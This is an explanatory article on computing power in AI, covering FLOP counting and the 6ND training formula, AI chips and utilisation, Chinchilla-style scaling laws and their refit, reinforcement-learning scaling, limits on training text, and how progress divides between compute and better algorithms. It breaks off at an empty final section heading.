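# Computing power and AI progress, from AI-specific chips to quantum computers

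## What computing power means in AI

Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic that computers perform to build and run AI systems. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the formula over huge amounts of data and correcting its errors. This takes so much arithmetic that developers buy or rent thousands of specialised chips. Chips and the time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

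"Compute" can mean the number of operations in one training run, the speed of a chip, the size of a company's fleet of chips, or the cost of all of it. An argument that holds for one of these may not hold for another.

### Counting operations

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people writing about AI often confuse the two by spelling both "FLOPS".

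A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text. A program measures how wrong the prediction was and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference means running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce output.

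Most of the arithmetic in both is matrix multiplication. A layer of a network takes in one list of numbers and produces another, and each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the first. The weights are parameters. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs twelve operations. The weights form one matrix, the lists for many tokens stack into a second, and the whole calculation is the product of the two.

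Networks have this form largely because of hardware. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that the arithmetic in a matrix product grows with the cube of the matrices' width, while the data to be moved grows only with the square. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 2 million input numbers, or 1,000 operations per number fetched. Doubling the width raises that to 2,000. Chips calculate much faster than they fetch data, so they spend less of their time waiting for data when networks are bigger.

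The twelve operations for six weights generalise. Running a model costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training costs more, because after this forward pass comes a backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers and needs two further matrix products at each one. One product gives the effect of each weight on the error, which the update requires. The other gives the effect of each of the layer's inputs, and the calculation for the preceding layer starts from that. Each is as large as the forward product, so the backward pass adds 4 operations to the forward pass's 2. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

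C = 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* when fitting formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open coding model, derives it the same way. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, also counts three large matrix products per layer, two of them in the backward pass.

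The formula omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its input. This step adds no parameters, and the computation it needs depends on the length of the text. The omission hardly matters for short texts. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* puts over 90% of the operations in the ordinary layers at 30 billion parameters. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates the ratio of attention's computation to everything else as the text length divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list that each layer passes on). In a model about 8,000 numbers wide, attention would need as much computation as everything else at around 64,000 tokens, and standard attention would need up to fifteen times as much at a million tokens. 6ND therefore seriously undercounts the computation needed to train on very long documents.

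GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is the standard worked example. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23. The small difference comes from a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. For T5, an older Google model in two halves, the same table counts 3 operations per parameter instead of 6, because each token passes through only one half. The formula counts only the parameters that each token actually uses.

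That distinction has become essential because many large models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. Beam, a model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its pretraining data (the bulk text from which it first learned) as 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula yields 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, about ten times the figure for GPT-3. Using total parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 21 times too high. Beam is nearly three times GPT-3's size but takes about an eighth as many operations to produce a token. All 501.3 billion parameters must still be held in memory, which the operation count doesn't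 measure.

### Speed, precision and utilisation

The time needed to train a model depends on the amount of arithmetic and the speed of the hardware. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2022 built for AI. Its peak rate is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s could in principle do 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% of that rate, training GPT-3 would take about 796,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

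Both the "16-bit" and the "40%" need explaining. Precision is the number of binary digits with which a chip stores each number. Thirty-two bits used to be normal in AI, and developers have since moved to 16, then 8, and in places 4. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values, so this is severe rounding, but networks tolerate a surprising amount of it, and Epoch AI gives the rule that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. The group also thinks that this source of speed is nearly exhausted, since there is little room below 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a chip research firm, lists these peak rates for four Nvidia products, in trillions of operations per second:

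| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 8 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 GB | 8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 8 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 72 |

NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists rates twice as large as those given here, including 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work. Those rates assume that half the weights are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training has no such zeros, so the lower, "dense" rates are the right ones for it. The formula C = 6ND also counts a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one equally, so two training runs with equal FLOP can differ fourfold or more in chip time.

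Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires and divided by the chip's peak rate at the precision in use. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training and lists 46% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 6,144 of its own chips.

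Chips spend much of the missing half waiting. Those that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and on a cluster of 512 GPUs, a careless choice of machines can make the work two to three times slower through network congestion alone, according to the same book. Some of the missing half is arithmetic that the measure deliberately excludes. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. How To Scale Your Model gives a figure of 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model handling 4 million tokens at a time. Developers therefore store only some of these results and calculate the rest a second time. The repeated calculations don't improve the model, and they aren't counted in 6ND or the utilisation figure.

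### Operations, capacity and money

GPT-3's training run also shows that "compute" can mean operations, hardware capacity or money. The run used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and the capacity in the example was a thousand H100s. Epoch AI works from a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that implies an average price of about $25,000 for chips of this generation, so a thousand would cost about $25 million. But the run would occupy them for only nine days. If the chips stay in service for four years, the run's share of the purchase price is about $160,000, before electricity, networking and other facility costs. "GPT-3's compute" could refer to either sum. The amount of computation a dollar buys also changes over time. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on an H100 in 2022 bought seventeen times as much computation as a dollar spent on Nvidia's leading chip of 2016.

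A company can also use computing power it doesn't own. Anthropic, for example, runs models on chips that belong to Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates estimates of what each developer uses from estimates of what each company owns, and lists research, training and inference as the three uses.

Here, training means the runs that produce a model for release, and research means the many smaller or abandoned runs in which developers find out what works. Inference for customers is usually called serving, and it can quickly outgrow the original training. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running the model takes 2, so serving matches training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For GPT-3, serving matches training at 900 billion tokens. For Beam, it matches pretraining at about 71 trillion.

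These uses overlap. After pretraining, Beam went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. The attempts themselves are inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes over 100 million of them, run on 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks. At their peak 16-bit rate, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, nineteen times the pretraining total. They will have performed far fewer, since generating text one token at a time leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory. Still, a training figure that covers only pretraining may omit much of the work, and a figure based on chips reserved may greatly overstate it.

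To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity, generally by comparing peak rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40% utilisation, that would be enough to repeat GPT-3's training in nine minutes, but in practice the job could not be spread over so many chips, or not at anything near 40% utilisation.

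The unit is convenient but fairly crude. An H100 and an H200 count the same because their peak rates are identical, although the H200 has 76% more memory and reads it 43% faster, which makes it better for serving large models. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s at 16 or 8 bits, but as 7.6 if its 4-bit rate is compared with the H100's fastest rate, so the measured size of a modern fleet depends on which precision the analyst picked. The unit also leaves out networking. Seventy-two GB300s work as one tightly linked group, while H100s come in groups of eight, and this difference can matter more than the peak rate for a model too big for eight chips.

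### How compute came to the centre

Neural networks are decades older than the chips that made them practical. Most people date the turning point to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network of 60 million parameters on two Nvidia gaming cards in under a week, and won the field's main competition, ImageNet, by a wide margin. Graphics cards happened to suit the job because drawing a scene, like training a network, means doing the same multiplications and additions on many numbers at once.

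Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the classic account of what such episodes have in common in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first. But over a period somewhat longer than a research project, compute gets much cheaper, the built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle, and a simpler method that can use the extra compute outperforms the specialized one. Sutton identifies two such methods, search and learning. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning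 from self-play added. Statistical methods had already replaced hand-built knowledge of words and phonemes in speech recognition, and learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes in computer vision.

The essay's prediction has held up well, but the main source of growth in compute has changed. Sutton credited the falling cost of computation, whereas Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year and the cost of those runs 3.5-fold, so most of the recent growth comes from larger budgets. The essay's evidence is a set of cases that Sutton chose, with no measurements. Each case combined more compute with a new method, such as self-play in Go or convolution in vision, and Sutton does not try to separate their contributions.

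## How much performance extra training compute buys

Scaling laws supply the measurements that Sutton's argument lacked. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

The usual measure of error is the loss. Researchers take text the model hasn't seen and record, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% (e^-2).

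The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in C = 6ND. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", and no amount of compute makes it possible to predict with certainty which one a writer chose. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite training data. The exponents set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling a model's size removes 21% of the size penalty, and doubling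 its data removes 18% of the data penalty.

### Splitting a budget between size and data

A compute budget C = 6ND fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) in the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. This gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Making the model 1% larger removes about α% of the size penalty, and the matching 1% cut in data adds about β% to the data penalty. At the best split these two effects cancel. If the left side is greater, the model is too small for its budget. Solving for N and D gives

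N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute should go to a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text. If α is smaller than β, model size should grow faster than the amount of text. The best split between the two for a very expensive training run therefore depends on small differences between fitted exponents, and the first two large studies of the question gave different answers.

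### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the refit

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The loss fell along power laws. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%, and ten times the compute, allocated well, cut it by 11%. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. The team estimated that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data.

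After GPT-3, developers made models larger without training them on much more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. In the first, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the best size was the one with the lowest loss. In the third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs. The best size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively,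 so size and data should grow about equally.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Training works best when this rate falls gradually and reaches its minimum as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and measured losses partway through, while the rate was still high. These losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. The distortion was worst at small compute budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer. As a result, the best model size appeared to start too low and rise too steeply with compute. Kaplan and colleagues also used much smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends as models grow.

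To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. The published constants give:

- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher's data penalty was nearly five times its size penalty. Chinchilla lost 0.03 by being smaller and gained 0.09 by reading more.

The constants themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, point to about 20. Without access to the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by converting the position and colour of each dot back into numbers. They found two faults. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100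 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which one of the lead authors of the original study confirmed. The refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The revised constants give a predicted loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, about half the original gap. But they support the practical advice even better than the original constants did. For Chinchilla's training compute, they give a model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built.

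The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per active parameter.

### What ten times more compute does

The refitted law and the best split together predict the loss for any budget. Starting from Chinchilla's:

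| Training compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Best data (tokens) | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 774 billion | 12.7 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the loss that remains above the floor E. The improvement shrinks by a third from row to row while compute rises tenfold, so each additional operation lowers the loss about one-fifteenth as much as in the row before. In the formula, returns diminish steadily but never reach zero, so "hitting a wall" is a poor description of this curve.

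Compute for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase, or one row down the table, takes about 17 months. On a fixed budget it would take nearly six years, because the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

The lower rows may be less accurate. The last row assumes nearly 200,000 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The formula also adds the two penalties, while Kaplan and colleagues used a form in which size and data interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On one large collection of runs, its prediction errors were about a third of the Chinchilla form's for extrapolations to larger models and less than half for extrapolations to more data, but only slightly smaller for the farthest extrapolations (2.32 against 2.46).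 The constants also describe one training method and one kind of data, and a better method can lower the whole curve.

### From loss to ability

A drop of a few hundredths in loss can come with much larger gains on the tasks users care about. With the original constants, the step from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.6% to 14.4%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, over a year later. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%.

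The gains were uneven, though. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score rose from 29.5% to 43.6%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it stayed at 81.8%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics (32% against 37%), and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction. So a lower loss predicted broad improvement, but not which abilities would improve or by how much.

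A smooth decline in loss can come with a sudden rise in ability, and the loss curve alone doesn't show when that rise will happen. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine, so the few that decide whether a proof or a program works barely affect it. Another is that small differences in accuracy compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds 61% of the time.

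The link is much tighter within one family of models trained on the same data by the same method. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues tested it in chess, where a program can check every move. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. The models' loss on human games closely predicted the ranking of their final puzzle scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. The same pattern held in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

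Training compute also predicts performance less well across different training methods. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so that growth alone doesn't explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that developers began using more compute for answers, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of its four measures, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on its setting, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

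### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of curve. Its usual measure is the pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and this can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve. With R_max for its ceiling and k for its steepness, it is

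R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k).

R_0 is the starting pass rate, and C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half of its possible gain. With a steepness k of 2, close to the value found for the best recipe tested, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute on the same model, problems and recipe can add only the last 1%.

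The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and regularly tested the model on them, giving it 16 attempts at each. In the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely.

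They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using 32-bit numbers in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, more than the difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So a curve may flatten just because the model is too small or the recipe is poor.

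In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. Reinforcement learning gave little when it started from a weak model, but the best share of compute to give it rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute also raised scores more for models that had been pretrained on more games. But when a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning added much less, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never considered, and sometimes made wrong moves more likely.

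These curves are much less well established than those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, the two fitted about equally well. When the researchers extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while a run that also included coding problems flattened like the S-curve. Predictions held up well in mathematics and less well in coding and planning. Researchers have checked pretraining laws over many orders of magnitude of compute, but these two tests of reinforcement learning extrapolated by only a factor of about two, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

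Studies also differ in how they measure training compute. Shen and colleagues count FLOP, while the other two groups count GPU-hours. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, divides the computation into generating attempts, grading them and updating the model. Its developers deliberately devoted more computation to grading, and a comparison that counts only the updates would miss that extra computation.

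### The limited stock of text

The main objection to extrapolating pretraining laws is that the text will run out. The last row of the table requires 39 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 216 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training datasets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is compute-optimal.

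If the supply of text stopped at 20 trillion tokens, the best amount for a run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, further compute could only enlarge the model. Under the refitted law, the benefit of adding compute would then shrink gradually. The first tenfold increase past that point would bring 84% of the improvement it would bring with unlimited text, the second 57% and the third 38%.

This calculation also assumes that a model reads each text only once, but training can repeat text. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law that treats compute and fresh data as separate quantities. It finds that modest extra compute beyond a single pass lowers the loss substantially. When data is scarce, it is best to add compute first and only later increase both compute and data.

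Villalobos and colleagues point to three other ways forward: synthetic data, which is text generated by models; learning from fields where data is plentiful; and methods that need less data. But a model trained on unfiltered synthetic data also learns its errors. The computer scientist Emily Wenger titled her 2024 commentary in *Nature*, cited in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), "AI produces gibberish when trained on too much AI-generated data".

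Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem, because a program or another model grades each attempt before the model learns from it. It can also reuse problems, and Khatri and colleagues went through the same set of about 53,000 many times. But it needs a supply of tasks that can be graded reliably. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured which kind of new material helps most when models learn to act over many steps, such as repairing software or using websites. New environments helped most, followed by new tasks and then additional recorded attempts. Dividing the budget accordingly was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of collecting more attempts.

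## Separating more compute from better algorithms

Better algorithms can substitute for more compute. "Algorithms" here means nearly everything except the amount of arithmetic, including the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a method needs less compute to reach a given performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

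*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it uses newer methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a better one. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods are therefore 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3 times as efficient. Physical compute tripled, while effective compute, measured as the FLOP the 2025 methods would need for the same performance, rose tenfold.

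One way to divide the credit is to use logarithms, which turn factors that multiply into terms that add. On a logarithmic scale, tripling is 48% of a tenfold increase, so extra compute supplied 48% of the growth in effective compute and better methods supplied the other 52%.

Compute supplies most of the growth in effective compute only if it grows faster than algorithmic efficiency. People who argue that compute drives AI progress usually leave out this condition. They reason that performance rises with compute when the method is fixed, and that compute has risen enormously, so compute must explain most of the progress. Scaling laws support the first premise, at least for loss, and the second is supported by frontier training runs, whose compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But methods also changed during that time, so the conclusion holds only if efficiency grew less than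 fivefold a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth fall on both sides of that rate.

### Measuring the gain

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) provides the standard historical estimate. Ho and colleagues collected results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the compute needed to reach a given loss could fall over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, summarizes their result as a roughly threefold fall each year. With compute growing fivefold a year, compute accounts for 59% of the combined progress. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms over the period they studied.

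Loss on plain text misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Benchmarks capture more of it, but each is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100%, and models soon pass from one group to the other. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues tackled this problem in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and assumed an S-shaped relation between them. In its simplest form, this is

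score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

One study estimated the capabilities of about 200 models and the difficulties of 40 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models had taken several benchmarks, the study could estimate all these values together and compare models that had never taken the same test. It then combined the capabilities with estimates of each model's training compute to separate the improvement that came with more compute from the improvement that came with time. Each year, models needed about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

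At sixfold, compute's share drops to 47%, so the popular conclusion depends on which estimate is used. The newer estimate covers later models and counts gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, which loss on plain text largely leaves out. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and that giving each model a single number is a simplification. The analysis also depends on estimates of training compute, which are often educated guesses for the leading closed models.

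### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying physical compute by an efficiency gain works only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain from the largest single improvement varies with scale.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" looks for the individual innovations behind the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which earlier estimates had put at 22,000-fold. The researchers removed key innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than tenfold again. That left a factor of more than 200 to explain. They then compared Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTMs, which read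 a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer's prediction error fell faster as compute increased. When they extrapolated this difference to large models, they could account for a total gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

A little algebra shows why a faster fall matters so much. Suppose that the loss above its floor is a × C^(−p) with the old method and b × C^(−q) with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs a compute C' at which the two losses are equal. The efficiency gain is then

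C'/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, as the definition of effective compute assumes. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A q only 11% larger than p would produce that increase.

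This dependence on scale also makes it unclear how to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. If a developer adopts mixtures of experts and moves from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, the new design contributes a factor of 1.1 when it is counted before the extra compute and a factor of 4 when it is counted after. The remaining factor of 3.6 exists only because both changed, so assigning it to either one is a matter of convention. The dependence on scale also means that small models have benefited much less than the headline figures suggest. Their gain of under 100-fold in eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

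*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on the same work and identifies one other large correction, the switch in 2022 from the advice on model size in Kaplan and colleagues' work to that in Hoffmann and colleagues'. The error in the earlier advice also made little difference until training runs became very large, which may be why researchers took years to notice it.

How much this distorts recent estimates depends on the time between measurements. Compute increases enormously over a decade, but Davidson suspects that AI companies compare their methods every few months. In the example at the start of this section, the company could measure the distortion by training a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. This correction is far smaller than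 the one for 2012 to 2023.

### Catching up with an old result

Some figures are much higher, but most of them measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute or money needed to repeat an old result. Frontier progress is the improvement that new methods bring at the largest budgets, where nobody has yet shown what is possible. Catching up is easier because followers can copy published methods, use better data and train on text generated by stronger models.

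MIRI estimated catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with benchmark scores and, for each level of capability, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The result is sensitive to where the lines start. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were among the early models at their levels, and many people believe that their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, even an ordinary successor would look like a large gain in efficiency. But the compute needed also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at several capability levels that include neither model, so these two don't account for the whole result.

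*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The run took about half of GPT-3's training compute and cost roughly $500,000. Magic's next model, trained with ten times more compute, had a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than any open base model. The first result is purely catch-up. The second is closer to frontier progress, though only among open models.

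Prices show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that is faster than for any other transformative technology. The cost of reaching a particular score can fall much faster. For example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

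These are costs of running models, so a 13-fold fall is not a 13-fold gain in training efficiency. Cheaper hardware explains a small part of the fall, since the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year. That leaves a factor of nearly nine to be explained by smaller models, better serving software, shorter answers and thinner profit margins. The fall also doesn't measure the price of the best available result, because developers keep paying more for each new frontier model even as last year's abilities get cheaper.

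### What the leading companies disclosed in 2026

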